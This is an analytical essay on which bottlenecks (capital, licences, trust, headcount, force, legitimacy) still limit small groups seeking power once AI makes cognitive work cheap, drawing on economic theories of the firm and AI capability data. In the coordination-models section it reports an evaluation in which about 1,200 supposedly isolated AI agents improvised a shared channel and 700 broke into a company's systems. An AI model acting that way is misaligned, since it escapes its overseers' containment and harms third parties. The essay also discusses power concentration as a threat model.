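# Bottlenecks AI leaves in place for small groups seeking power

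## What small groups gain from cheap AI, and how to tell what they still lack

AI systems now do much of the analysis, programming, writing and planning that organizations used to hire staff to do, often for a small fraction of what the labour would cost. Large organizations, such as ministries and big companies, owe some of their power to having thousands of people who can do this work for a single purpose, which a few friends cannot match on their own. If a few people can buy as much of this work as a thousand employees would do, what still stops them from having the power of a thousand-person organization?

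A thousand-person company has more than its employees' thinking. It has a bank account and probably a credit line, leases, insurance, customers who have dealt with it before, and perhaps a licence that took two years to get. It also has a thousand people who can testify, vote, show up in person or refuse an order. A group of ten can get some of these in an afternoon but may never get others.

Cheap cognition here means intellectual work that AI does at a small fraction of the cost of human labour. A small group is one person, or up to a few dozen people acting together, without a large staff. Power is the ability to bring about results that depend on other people, including people who would resist. Evicting a tenant or getting a bill through parliament takes power in this sense, while proving a theorem takes only skill.

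A bottleneck is an input that limits the result no matter how much of the other inputs one adds. A bakery with one oven does not bake more bread by hiring a tenth baker. One can test whether a small group has a bottleneck other than AI by giving it ten times as much AI and seeing whether the result grows. If it does not, the group lacks some other input.

Groups of the same size can start with very different amounts of power. An insider group already controls an army, a government or a leading AI developer, and an outsider group controls none of these. A president with four loyal aides is an insider group. Five founders with little money are outsiders, and so are five billionaires, although they have far more resources.

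### What AI can do in late 2026, and what it costs

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures an AI agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours a human expert would need, that the agent can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. In January, METR (2026) found that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's results on longer, more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to The Information, as relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the price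 of a fixed level of performance has fallen 13-fold per year. Open models, which anyone may download and run, still have a small market share, although Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) described them in January as "increasingly comparable in performance" to closed ones.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why a week-long horizon is less than it sounds. The human times come from people new to the project, the tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers, whereas most jobs involve other people and aren't scored this way. The November update added tasks that call for judgment. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable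 Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real office tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

Price figures need the same care, because they depend on what is being bought. Roodman and Bye, who also work at Epoch, looked for the cheapest model that reached a given score on exams and games. In less than 18 months from early 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. The price of a capability falls 75-fold a year when it is new and 4.7-fold a year after two years. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built an index from 21,024 posted prices and found that, adjusted for quality, prices only halved about every year. The price per completed task stopped falling, because sellers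 bill by the token, a small unit of text, and newer models that reason at length before answering increase token use faster than the price per token drops. Both findings can hold, because a group content with last year's capability can buy the cheapest model that has it and benefit from the steep fall, while a group that wants the best work available today may well see no fall in its bill.

OpenAI's own researchers are in that second position, and their use of AI gives a rough price for the thousand employees. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the median researcher's agents cost about $2,400 a day at list prices in October, up from $1,500 in September, and the agents put in 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, or about $420 per agent workday. Spending among the heaviest-using tenth reached about $23,000 a day,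 enough for around 55 agent workdays at that rate. Twenty people spending that much would get more than a thousand agent workdays a day for about $460,000, or $115 million over a year of 250 working days. The $420 figure is crude because it may mix a median with an average, and an agent may do much more or much less in eight hours than a person does. Still, twenty people can already buy thinking on roughly the scale of a thousand-person staff, though most groups that size couldn't afford it. A 13-fold fall in prices over a year would cut the daily bill to about $35,000, but that trend was measured on exam questions, and Zhu's result gives reason to doubt that it carries over to day-long agent work.

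Small groups would also run out of attention. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, uses OpenAI's and Google's internal records to estimate the length of task that agents can complete with 80% reliability. The estimates are about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Some of the gap may come from which tasks people choose to give the agents. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed the mix of tasks as the models improved, and if they moved on to harder ones, the success rates understate the progress.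 Even so, an agent that fails at about half of its afternoon-long tasks is useful only to someone who can tell which ones failed, and a small group has few people to check.

### Seven constraints and three ways past them

Besides money for AI and people to check it, a group that wants power may run short of any of the following:

- capital and physical assets: money, land, machines, and the data centres on which AI itself runs
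- legal standing and licences: legal personhood, which is the standing to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in one's own name, and official permission for regulated work such as banking
- compliance and liability: the means to follow the rules, and enough assets or insurance to pay for the harm one may cause
- trust: the willingness of customers, lenders and partners to rely on the group
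- headcount: the number of real people who will vote, strike, march or sign
- force: the ability to make decisions stick by violence or the credible threat of it
- legitimacy: the belief of others that the group has the right to decide, which helps it win recognition from states, courts and banks

A group can try to get past any of these bottlenecks by owning the missing thing, renting it, or replacing it with AI. Renting here means paying another organization for the use of its licence, assets, staff or reputation. For example, ten people who want to sell a new medicine could build a laboratory, pay a contract laboratory, or have AI predict enough of the results that they need fewer experiments. They also need permission to sell the medicine. They can apply for it themselves or work through a company that already has it, but they can't replace it with AI, because a regulator has to grant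 it even if AI writes the application.

Owning a resource is slow and expensive, but few people can then take it away. Renting is quicker, but the owner can raise the price or withdraw access. AI itself is the clearest example. Brookings reports that three companies control roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud computing, and that closed models account for about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue. When OpenAI changed the terms on which other software could connect to its GPT-3.5 model, hundreds of applications that depended on it faced costly migrations. A group that uses rented AI in place of employees leaves the provider in control of that workforce. It can avoid depending on the model's owner by running an open model on its own machines, if it can afford them.

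Whether AI can replace people in a task depends on who has to accept the substitute. A program can find a fault in code whatever anyone thinks of the program. But a petition with ten thousand AI signatures is worth nothing once parliament learns that AI signed it.

### Three views of where this leads

On the rivalry view, small groups will come to rival large organizations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has predicted a one-person company worth a billion dollars. The best argument for the view comes from Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, who draws a warning from it. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, she said that it is hard to turn money into human labour, because people have particular skills, refuse some work, and stop working well together beyond a certain number. She argued that AI has none of these limits, and that whoever has the computing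 power can make more copies immediately. Access is also cheap. Noam Brown of OpenAI claims that $20 a month now buys a model that surpasses top human intelligence in some domains. Zvi quotes him in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, but finds that the same model struggles to work out what its user wanted.

An OpenAI survey partly supports the rivalry view. The company asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports a median answer of 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. Agents can evidently stand in for many colleagues. But the respondents were judging the value of colleagues inside a firm that supplies the money, data centres and lawyers. They were also willing to give up a larger share of headcount than of computing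 power, as one would expect if physical assets become the scarcer input.

According to the bottleneck view, if everyone can buy thinking, including every large competitor, it stops being an advantage. The advantage passes to whoever holds the things that remain scarce, and large organizations hold most of them. Brookings makes a narrower argument about AI markets only, that control of data, computing power and models will decide who gets to compete. Extending that argument to insurance, licences and soldiers requires separate evidence for each. The weak point of the bottleneck view is renting. If large organizations compete to lease out what they own, ten people can use a factory without owning it, so anyone defending the view needs to show why the owner would refuse, overcharge or be legally barred from leasing.

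On the insider view, AI mainly frees those who already hold power from depending on others. Anyone who wants to run a company of Amazon's size, invade a country or launch a coup needs many people to cooperate, and the chance that they will refuse limits what a leader can attempt. Hadshar expects AI to remove that limit. An insider group already has money, licences and armed force, so most of the seven constraints restrict it far less than they restrict an outsider.

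Insiders at AI companies may also have better AI than anyone can rent. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarizes an 11-week METR investigation at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI, including models that Anthropic has not released. Staff who used the strongest internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That estimate comes from interviews and informal polls, and outsiders can check little of the rest because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to a notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Zvi's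 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies in general have internal models more powerful than the public ones.

Hadshar told Qureshi that if AI stayed at its level of December 2025, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the range history has already seen. Her worry is about systems that can do most or all human work, and the judgment tests of November 2026 show that AI cannot yet do this. She also grants that almost everyone, including some current elites, would lose from extreme concentration and so has a reason to block it. But she thinks that events may move too fast, that people may not see what is happening, and that rising returns to capital could buy off those best placed to object. Much also depends on why an insider group needs its staff. AI can replace an analyst whose analysis the leader needs,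 but it is less clear that it can replace a guard whom the leader needs at the gate.

If the rivalry view is right, outsider groups should be getting results that used to require a large organization, without hidden backing from one. If the bottleneck view is right, small groups should do very well at work that consists of thinking but repeatedly stall for lack of the same few inputs, whose owners should grow richer. If the insider view is right, heads of governments, armies and AI companies should be able to shed or ignore staff without losing output or control. The bottleneck and insider views can both be true, since insiders may already have exactly the inputs that outsiders lack.

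Testing these predictions takes several kinds of evidence, and the gap between METR's horizons and the companies' own records shows why one kind can't stand in for another. Economic theory can identify which input would limit a result under stated assumptions, but it does not measure how scarce that input is. Statutes and court rulings determine what a group may legally do today, but a parliament can change them. Statistics show how common something is, but they mostly cover existing firms and miss those that never opened. Experiments can isolate what AI adds, but usually over hours or days and without anyone working against the participants. Histories and case reports cover years and include opponents, but they over-represent groups that somebody thought worth writing about.

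## Economic theory: what large organizations supply besides thinking

Economists have argued for almost ninety years about why companies exist. An entrepreneur could, in principle, buy every part and every hour of work from independent suppliers instead of hiring anyone. Most production doesn't work this way, so an organization must give its members something they can't easily buy from one another. AI makes thinking cheap for everyone, but a small group still needs a source for whatever else an organization supplies.

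### Why firms exist

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Ronald Coase gave the classic explanation of why firms exist. Using a market costs money because a buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a separate contract for each transaction. An employment contract replaces many of those contracts with one, in which the employee agrees to follow instructions within limits. Coase expected a firm to grow until organizing one more transaction internally costs as much as making it on the market.

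AI could lower most of these costs. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check compliance very cheaply. A group of ten could then get from suppliers much of what a large company gets from its own departments. But the same agents also make a large company cheaper to run. Coase noticed this problem with the telephone, writing in a footnote that it would make firms smaller only if it cut the cost of using markets by more than it cut the cost of organizing work within a firm.

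In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz looked to teamwork to explain why firms exist. When two men load a crate onto a truck together, nobody can tell from the result how hard each of them lifted, so each may slack a little. The team does better if one person watches the others and keeps whatever is left after paying them, because that person has a reason to watch well. AI makes it easier to watch people, and a group that relies on AI agents has fewer people to watch.

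The agents themselves need watching, though, even when they work hard. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) cites tests from 2025 in which teams of AI agents failed at 41–87% of their tasks because they worked at cross purposes, lost information in handoffs or checked their results badly. It also describes a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation improvised a shared message board, and 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

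David Kreps, in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990), treated the firm as the carrier of a reputation. Suppose customers pay in advance, and a supplier earns $10,000 by doing a job properly or $15,000 by doing it badly. If later customers find out, cheating brings in an extra $5,000 once and costs $10,000 on every later job. Honesty is then more profitable only if the chance of getting another job after each one is better than one in three. Customers who think the supplier will soon be gone have no reason to pay in advance. A firm can outlast the people in it, and its owners can sell its name, so even an owner about to retire loses money by ruining the firm's reputation.

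AI may let ten people serve more customers and build a track record sooner. It also makes it easy to cheat, close down and come back with a new name and a convincing website, which gives customers a reason to distrust all new names. On balance, AI probably makes an old reputation more valuable.

In *The Essential Role of Organizational Law* (2000), Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman argue that stopping an owner's personal creditors from seizing the firm's machines is more important than limited liability, which stops the firm's creditors from seizing the owner's house. Because of this protection, a bank that lends to a bakery needn't look into the baker's gambling debts. Without such a law, every owner would need a waiver from every personal creditor, present and future. AI could draft the waivers, but it couldn't stop an owner from quietly borrowing from someone who hadn't signed one.

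So AI cognition doesn't replace this function of the law. But two people with a registered company get the same legal protection as a multinational, so the protection is a reason to form a company, but not a reason to form a large one. The multinational's advantage is having more assets to protect, which matters to lenders.

### Hold-up

Oliver Williamson extended Coase's work from the 1970s onwards, focusing on investments that are worth far more in one relationship than anywhere else. A buyer who could choose among many suppliers before making such an investment depends on one afterwards, and that supplier can demand better terms, a problem economists call hold-up.

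Suppose ten people have designed a hearing aid and want a factory to make it. They first have to spend $6 million on tooling that fits only that factory's machines. The hearing aids will sell for $20 million and cost the factory $10 million to make, so the project is worth $4 million. The two sides agree on a price of $12 million for the factory's work, which leaves each side a $2 million profit.

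Once the group has paid for the tooling, the factory says its costs have gone up and asks for more money. If the talks fail, the group has spent $6 million on tooling it can't use and has nothing to sell. If they succeed, the two sides share $10 million, the difference between sales and production costs. The tooling isn't deducted because that money is already spent. With an even split, the factory charges $15 million and the group keeps $5 million, $1 million less than it spent on the tooling. Ten people who expect this won't buy the tooling, so neither side gets any of the $4 million the project would have made after all costs.

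AI could help somewhat by drafting a contract that covers more of the factory's possible excuses, or by finding a second factory that can use the same tooling. It could also reduce the investment at risk. If half of the $6 million pays for engineers whose work AI makes almost free, the group risks only $3 million and still earns $2 million after the factory demands better terms. If all of it pays for steel and machine time, making engineering work cheaper doesn't reduce the amount at risk. Buying the factory would end the problem, but that takes capital.

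A small group that rents AI faces the same risk. After the group has spent a year fitting its work around one provider's model, the provider can change the terms, as OpenAI did for applications that depended on GPT-3.5.

*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, 1986) and *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and John Moore, 1990) explain what buying the factory would achieve. No contract covers every event, and the owner of an asset decides what happens to it in the cases the contract leaves out. Because the owner can deny others the use of the asset, the owner has more bargaining power and so more reason to invest. Everyone else has less reason to invest, so ownership should go to those whose investment matters most.

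Better drafting can close some of the gaps in a contract, but it doesn't give anyone control of a factory. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, expect contracts to stay incomplete even between machines, partly because the machines themselves create more situations that a contract would have to cover.

### Cheaper markets and the platforms that run them

Coase's argument implies that firms will shift what they make themselves and what they buy, and Shahidi and colleagues expect these shifts to be large. If using markets became cheaper but running a firm did not, firms would buy more and make less, which favours smaller units. Some of the gains would go to buyers who lack a purchasing department. Most people buy a house perhaps once a decade and face professionals who deal in houses every day, and an AI agent that draws on millions of past transactions could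 offset that disadvantage. AI agents can also keep many negotiations going at once for months, because their time costs only computing.

Shahidi and colleagues also list reasons why this might go wrong. When every applicant can send a tailored letter to every employer, employers receive too many letters and find it harder to pick the right person. When one person can pose as thousands, sellers and platforms need proof of identity. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond with posting fees or identity checks, so that participation again takes money or effort. They also note that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, which largely didn't happen.

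The agent that negotiates for a user can come from the platform or be the user's own. Shahidi and colleagues compare a platform's agent to the shoes a bowling alley lends its customers, and it may steer users towards what suits the platform. A user's own agent lacks that bias, but the platform may slow it down or block it. Rothschild, in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, a comment on their paper, adds that big platforms could keep both customers and market power by restricting how agents communicate. A small group's agents therefore make dealing cheaper only with parties that give them access.

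### Why one owner might run everything

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect firms to grow larger. They start from Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that nobody can plan an economy from the centre because the necessary knowledge is scattered among the people on the spot. They ask how that argument changes if AI can collect the knowledge.

Their model, which uses the theory of Grossman, Hart and Moore, applies to a cafe chain with a headquarters and two local managers. All three can make efforts that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and they bargain over the income afterwards. Each keeps only part of the income their effort adds, so each tends to make too little effort. The better owner is the one whose ownership gives the three together more incentive to make these efforts.

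The bargaining follows the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the three could join. In a third of the orders, a manager joins last and completes the chain. In a sixth, she joins after headquarters but before the other manager. In the remaining half, she joins before headquarters and has to manage alone, since Brynjolfsson and Hitzig rule out deals between the two managers.

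One unit is the value a little more of her effort adds when she and headquarters together have one cafe. When she joins last, she gets the same pay whoever owns the cafes, so those cases don't affect the comparison.

If headquarters owns both cafes, she and headquarters can run them jointly, and her effort adds λ units, where the coordination multiplier λ is how many times more her effort is worth when the cafes run together. This case has a weight of one sixth. On her own she has no cafe and adds nothing, so central ownership gives her λ/6.

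If she owns her cafe, she and headquarters have only that cafe between them, which gives her 1/6. On her own she can still realize a fraction α of the unit, with a weight of one half, so local ownership gives her 1/6 + α/2.

Central ownership gives a manager the stronger incentive when λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or equivalently λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafes, so above this threshold central ownership yields more in total. The threshold is 1.6 if a manager can realize a fifth of the value alone (α = 0.2) and 4 if she can realize all of it. If she can realize none of it, any gain from coordination is enough. Central ownership can also yield more below the threshold, for example when headquarters' efforts matter much more than the managers'.

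This changes if only the manager knows how to run her cafe and she can't pass that knowledge on. Even if headquarters owns both cafes, with one manager present it can run only hers, because the other cafe is useless without its own manager's knowledge. The multiplier disappears, and central ownership gives her 1/6 instead of λ/6. Local ownership still gives her 1/6 + α/2. If α is 0.2, she gets 0.27 under local ownership and 0.17 under central ownership. Headquarters has the same incentives either way, so local ownership is better however large λ is, which is Hayek's conclusion.

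AI can turn the manager's knowledge into something headquarters can own. Sales records show what the neighbourhood buys, and models trained on transcripts or eye movements learn skills that people can't put into words. Once the knowledge can be transferred with the cafe, the threshold of 1 + 3α applies again. Mrs. Fields Cookies did a simple version of this in the 1980s, when headquarters used software to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples.

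Headquarters must also be able to use all this information. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend the model to N similar cafes, of which headquarters can handle only K at once. The threshold becomes (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). With ten cafes and α = 0.2, headquarters needs a multiplier of about 2.5 if it can handle five cafes at once, but only about 1.2 if it can handle all ten. By increasing the number headquarters can handle, AI favours central ownership here as well.

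They also describe conditions that favour local control. Some knowledge may be hard to collect, especially knowledge of rare cases and of what a person notices face to face. Some decisions, such as those of a rover on Mars, can't wait for a distant centre. Competition law, privacy law or professional licensing may forbid centralization even where it would be worthwhile, and people may insist on a human judge.

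A further condition, whether headquarters' knowledge becomes easy to copy, matters more to small groups. If that happens, a cafe might do without headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept this but think headquarters keeps its advantage where coordination matters a lot and managers can do little alone.

In their model, a "larger" firm is one with more assets under one owner, even if its headquarters employs few people. Ten people who own a thousand cafes and run them with AI would count as a large firm. The result therefore favours a small group that already owns many assets over one that would have to start with a single cafe.

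### Models of coordination from 2026

*The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) predicts nearly the opposite for fast-changing fields. Its argument starts with the cost of connecting suppliers. Linking each of 100 suppliers directly to every other means maintaining 4,950 links, but only 100 are needed if they all use a shared technical standard. A "headless" firm would consist mainly of this thin shared layer, which would connect users' requests to a market of specialized AI agents that do the work.

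Somebody still has to check the suppliers' work. This stays manageable if tests can be reused across jobs and the suppliers' results don't depend much on each other. When results have to agree, every pair needs checking, so doubling the number of suppliers on a task roughly quadruples the checking. Klein and Wieczorek therefore don't expect headless firms to keep bank ledgers or run safety-critical machinery.

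The prediction is that large firms will break up in law, medicine and software, where knowledge goes out of date quickly and a specialist can spread the cost of keeping up over hundreds of clients. The reverse is predicted for logistics and manufacturing, because AI reduces the amount of information a big hierarchy loses on the way up, and because knowledge in these fields changes slowly, which gives specialists less of an advantage.

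Even a headless firm could become centralized again, and Klein and Wieczorek describe four ways in which this might happen:

- The company that runs the shared layer may take control of identity, ranking and prices and become a gatekeeper.
- Interfaces that change with every task may confuse users so much that coordination gets difficult again.
- Falling AI prices may not make the work cheap, because users ask for more reasoning and because the cost of a mistake grows with the value of the deal.
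- Customers may want someone to answer for the result, so that mid-sized firms survive as "trust boutiques", which sell accountability and leave the work to agents.

If an AI agent ruins one in every thousand $10 million contracts and the whole sum is lost, the expected loss is $10,000 per contract, however little the computing costs. Klein and Wieczorek worry most about a gatekeeper that also takes on the liability, because it would in effect be the old integrated company again. Apart from the confusing interfaces, all these paths depend on things small groups tend to lack: control over access, money to pay for errors, and a name customers trust.

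They have not tested the model on company data, and they assume that checking costs rise more slowly than the number of suppliers in a task. They also founded a company that builds infrastructure for such agents, so they have a stake in the prediction.

*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) considers how many people a manager can supervise in a working day. If each subordinate takes up a tenth of the day, the manager can supervise ten people. AI can take over the routine part of this work, but the manager still makes some decisions, such as an editor's choice whether to run a contested story. If those decisions take up a fiftieth of the day per subordinate, the manager can supervise at most fifty people, however much AI takes over. The number can grow without limit only if the time spent on these decisions falls to zero.

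A large firm gets around the limit by adding managers, but a small group that keeps adding them stops being small. Farach is writing about human subordinates and warns that supervision of AI agents needs to be tested separately. If each agent took at least the same fiftieth of a person's attention, twenty people could direct at most 1,000 agents. Twenty people spending as much as OpenAI's heaviest users could buy about that many agent workdays per day, so their attention would run out at about the same point as a very generous budget. However, nobody has measured the fiftieth, and Farach assumes that such a floor exists.

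Imas and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, distinguish competence (skill at tasks such as coding or writing) from coordination (the ability to work well with others). The other models tend to treat these as one ability. In Imas and colleagues' example, more competence raises output per worker by the same proportion at every firm size, so the best size doesn't change. More coordination raises the best size, which is 1.75/(1 − c) − 1, where c is the average coordination ability in the firm. The best size is 6 workers at c = 0.75 and about 57 at c = 0.97.

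Once c passes 1, output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows, so there is no best size. In a large enough market, one AI firm then does almost all production, while smaller markets still have room for firms that employ people.

On this account, most recent progress in AI need not make firms larger, because it has made AI more competent, not better at coordinating. In a September 2026 interview cited by Imas and colleagues, Noam Brown credits less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to agents working together and the rest to single agents working for longer. This favors small groups for now, but if AI learns to coordinate, the advantage in large markets will pass to whoever can run the most copies.

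The same model gives another reason why organizations of people survive. A coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has an overall competence of 1.8, because the weaker skill holds back the stronger, and a writer with the opposite scores has the same overall competence. A team with equal numbers of both reaches 5. Copies of one AI model share the same weaknesses, so adding copies doesn't fill the gaps as adding a different person does. But a few people with well-chosen skills can get much of this benefit.

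### What theory cannot settle

These predictions differ mainly because they rest on different values for quantities that nobody has measured. If AI keeps getting cheaper, there could be many tiny firms or one giant, depending on the size of λ, how much managerial attention AI can't replace, and whether agents learn to work together. Imas and colleagues stress that their scenarios are not forecasts. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig offer evidence of centralization, such as the growth of retail chains, but nearly all of it predates the AI they are writing about.

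The models also assume that people settle on the arrangement that creates the most value. In the cafe example, the three parties jointly choose who will own what before they begin. But ten people with no money can't buy a factory even if they would make the best use of it, and the factory's owner may not want to sell. Whether such a group can raise the money depends on lenders, whom these models mostly leave out.

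Nobody in these theories has to obey anyone, either, because workers and customers can always leave and the parties fight only over prices. A group that wants power needs results from people who would resist, and the theory of the firm explains little about such people. It also takes the enforcement of property rights for granted. If a factory's old manager changes the locks to keep out the new owners, Grossman, Hart and Moore assume that a court and the police will get the owners back in.

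## Economic models of one scarce input among many cheap ones

Theories of the firm help identify what a small group has to get from others, but not how much the group loses by going without it. If thinking becomes a thousand times more plentiful and nothing else changes, a group might produce hundreds of times as much as before or only about twice as much, depending on how well thinking can replace the other inputs.

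### A thousand times more thinking

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Suppose thinking gets 10% cheaper compared with machine time. At an elasticity of 0.5, firms use about 5% more thinking per hour of machine time, so thinking takes a smaller share of their spending. At an elasticity of 2, they use about 20% more, and its share grows. Economists usually call inputs complements if the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

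Take the ten people who want to make hearing aids, and suppose they need only cognition (C) and factory time (S), with equal weights. The standard formula is

output = (½C^r + ½S^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ and σ is the elasticity.

With one unit each of cognition and factory time, output is 1, and in a competitive market each input earns half of it. Cognition then rises to 1,000 units while factory time stays at 1.

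At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and output is 1/(½/1,000 + ½), or about 2. The first tenfold increase in cognition produces most of that gain, bringing output to 1.8. Factory time now earns 99.9% of the income, and doubling it would double output. At an elasticity of 2, r is ½ and output is (½√1,000 + ½)², or about 266. Factory time earns about 3% of the income, and doubling it would add less than 3% to output, so it is no longer a bottleneck.

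| Elasticity | Output | Factory time's share of income | Factory time's income (0.5 at the start) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | almost 100% | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 99.9% | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 16.6 | 68% | 11.3 |
| 1 | 31.6 | 50% | 15.8 |
| 2 | 266 | 3% | 8.2 |

When thinking is a poor substitute for factory time, the factory's owner gets almost all of the output, but total output is low. The owner earns four times as much when the elasticity of substitution is 2 as when it is 0.5, despite getting a far smaller share. An owner should therefore welcome some substitution if the goal is to make money, but not if it is to be indispensable.

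### What the elasticity might be

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this reasoning to the US economy. They model production as many tasks that people or machines can do, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks. Every task is then a "weak link", meaning that total output stays finite even with an infinite amount of all the others.

Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of US private-sector income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% to 3.0%. This is some evidence for a low elasticity of substitution, because the share should have risen if computers were good substitutes for other inputs. However, the data come from a 2024 release and miss most of the recent spending on AI, and older computers could do only a small part of what people mean by thinking.

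The figure of 0.3 comes from studies of how easily capital replaces labour, most of which estimate an elasticity between 0.3 and 0.7. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, also take a value from research on capital and labour in manufacturing. They divide the economy into intelligence work, which people can do remotely, and physical work, which requires someone to be present and so includes surgery and classroom teaching. If the two are complements, the returns to more intelligence level off however fast AI grows. For example, better software can reduce a car plant's scrap, but the speed of its machines still limits output.

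Nobody has measured the elasticity of substitution between AI and the things a small group lacks, such as a licence or a credit history. It surely varies by project, because thinking can replace most of the other inputs needed to write software but not those needed to run a port.

### When one step can sink the project

Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, a project fails if any one of its steps fails, so its chance of success is the steps' chances of success multiplied together.

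Suppose a small group must complete ten steps to open a bank. Nine involve planning, programming and paperwork, and each has an 80% chance of success. The tenth is getting a licence, which such a group has a 10% chance of doing. The overall chance of success is 0.8⁹ × 0.1, or about 1.3%. If AI raises the chance of success on each of the nine steps to 99%, the overall chance rises almost sevenfold, to 9.1%, but even perfect work on those steps can't raise it above 10%.

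AI has made the licence more valuable. Doubling the chance of getting it would have added 1.3 percentage points before AI and now adds 9.1. In a 2015 passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), the economist David Autor made the general point that when machines make some steps cheaper or more reliable, the remaining human steps gain value.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that people can spend the time AI saves them on the tasks that remain. Suppose a founder divides an eight-hour day equally among four tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the time she gives it. If AI takes over two of them, she can spend four hours instead of two on each of the others, which doubles the quality of each and multiplies their combined quality by four. Overall quality rises even if AI does its two tasks only 60% as well as she did, because 0.6 × 0.6 × 4 is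 1.44. The would-be bankers could spend the saved time with the regulator, and if that raises their chance of a licence from 10% to 20%, their overall chance rises to 18%. The extra time doesn't help if the regulator turns them down because they lack capital.

The position of the scarce step in a workflow can also matter. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) finds that the gain from automating a step depends on whether AI can also do the steps next to it. A signature that only a licensed person may give would presumably reduce a group's gains from AI more in the middle of a workflow than at the end.

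Multiplication also makes it easier to do damage than to build. If a bank depends on ten steps that each work 99% of the time, it succeeds about 90% of the time, but an attacker who disables a single step stops it completely. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that weak links may therefore speed up the risks of AI even as they slow its benefits, for example if someone uses an AI that excels at software to hack the financial system. A group that can credibly threaten such an attack may win concessions, which are a kind of power, with few of the inputs it would need to run a bank itself.

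### Amodei's list of limits

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked in October 2024 what would hold back AI that was smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and ran in millions of copies. In Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, the central idea is the marginal return to intelligence, which is how much more gets done when intelligence increases a little and everything else stays the same. The return is low where something else is the bottleneck. Amodei lists five such limits:

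- the speed of the outside world, since cells grow and people reply at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones
- missing data, as in particle physics, where theories are plentiful but accelerator results are rare
- intrinsic complexity, because small errors in a chaotic system grow so fast that even enormous computing power extends a forecast only slightly
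- constraints from humans, such as laws, habits and the behaviour of governments
- physical laws, such as the speed of light

The list is about how fast science and society can improve, so it only partly fits a group seeking power. Licences, votes and legitimacy all fall under constraints from humans, which Amodei partly treats as limits that a well-behaved AI would choose to respect. A group willing to break the law could ignore some of them but would still need other people to cooperate. Money isn't listed as a separate limit, perhaps because Amodei assumes the AI already has a data centre to run in.

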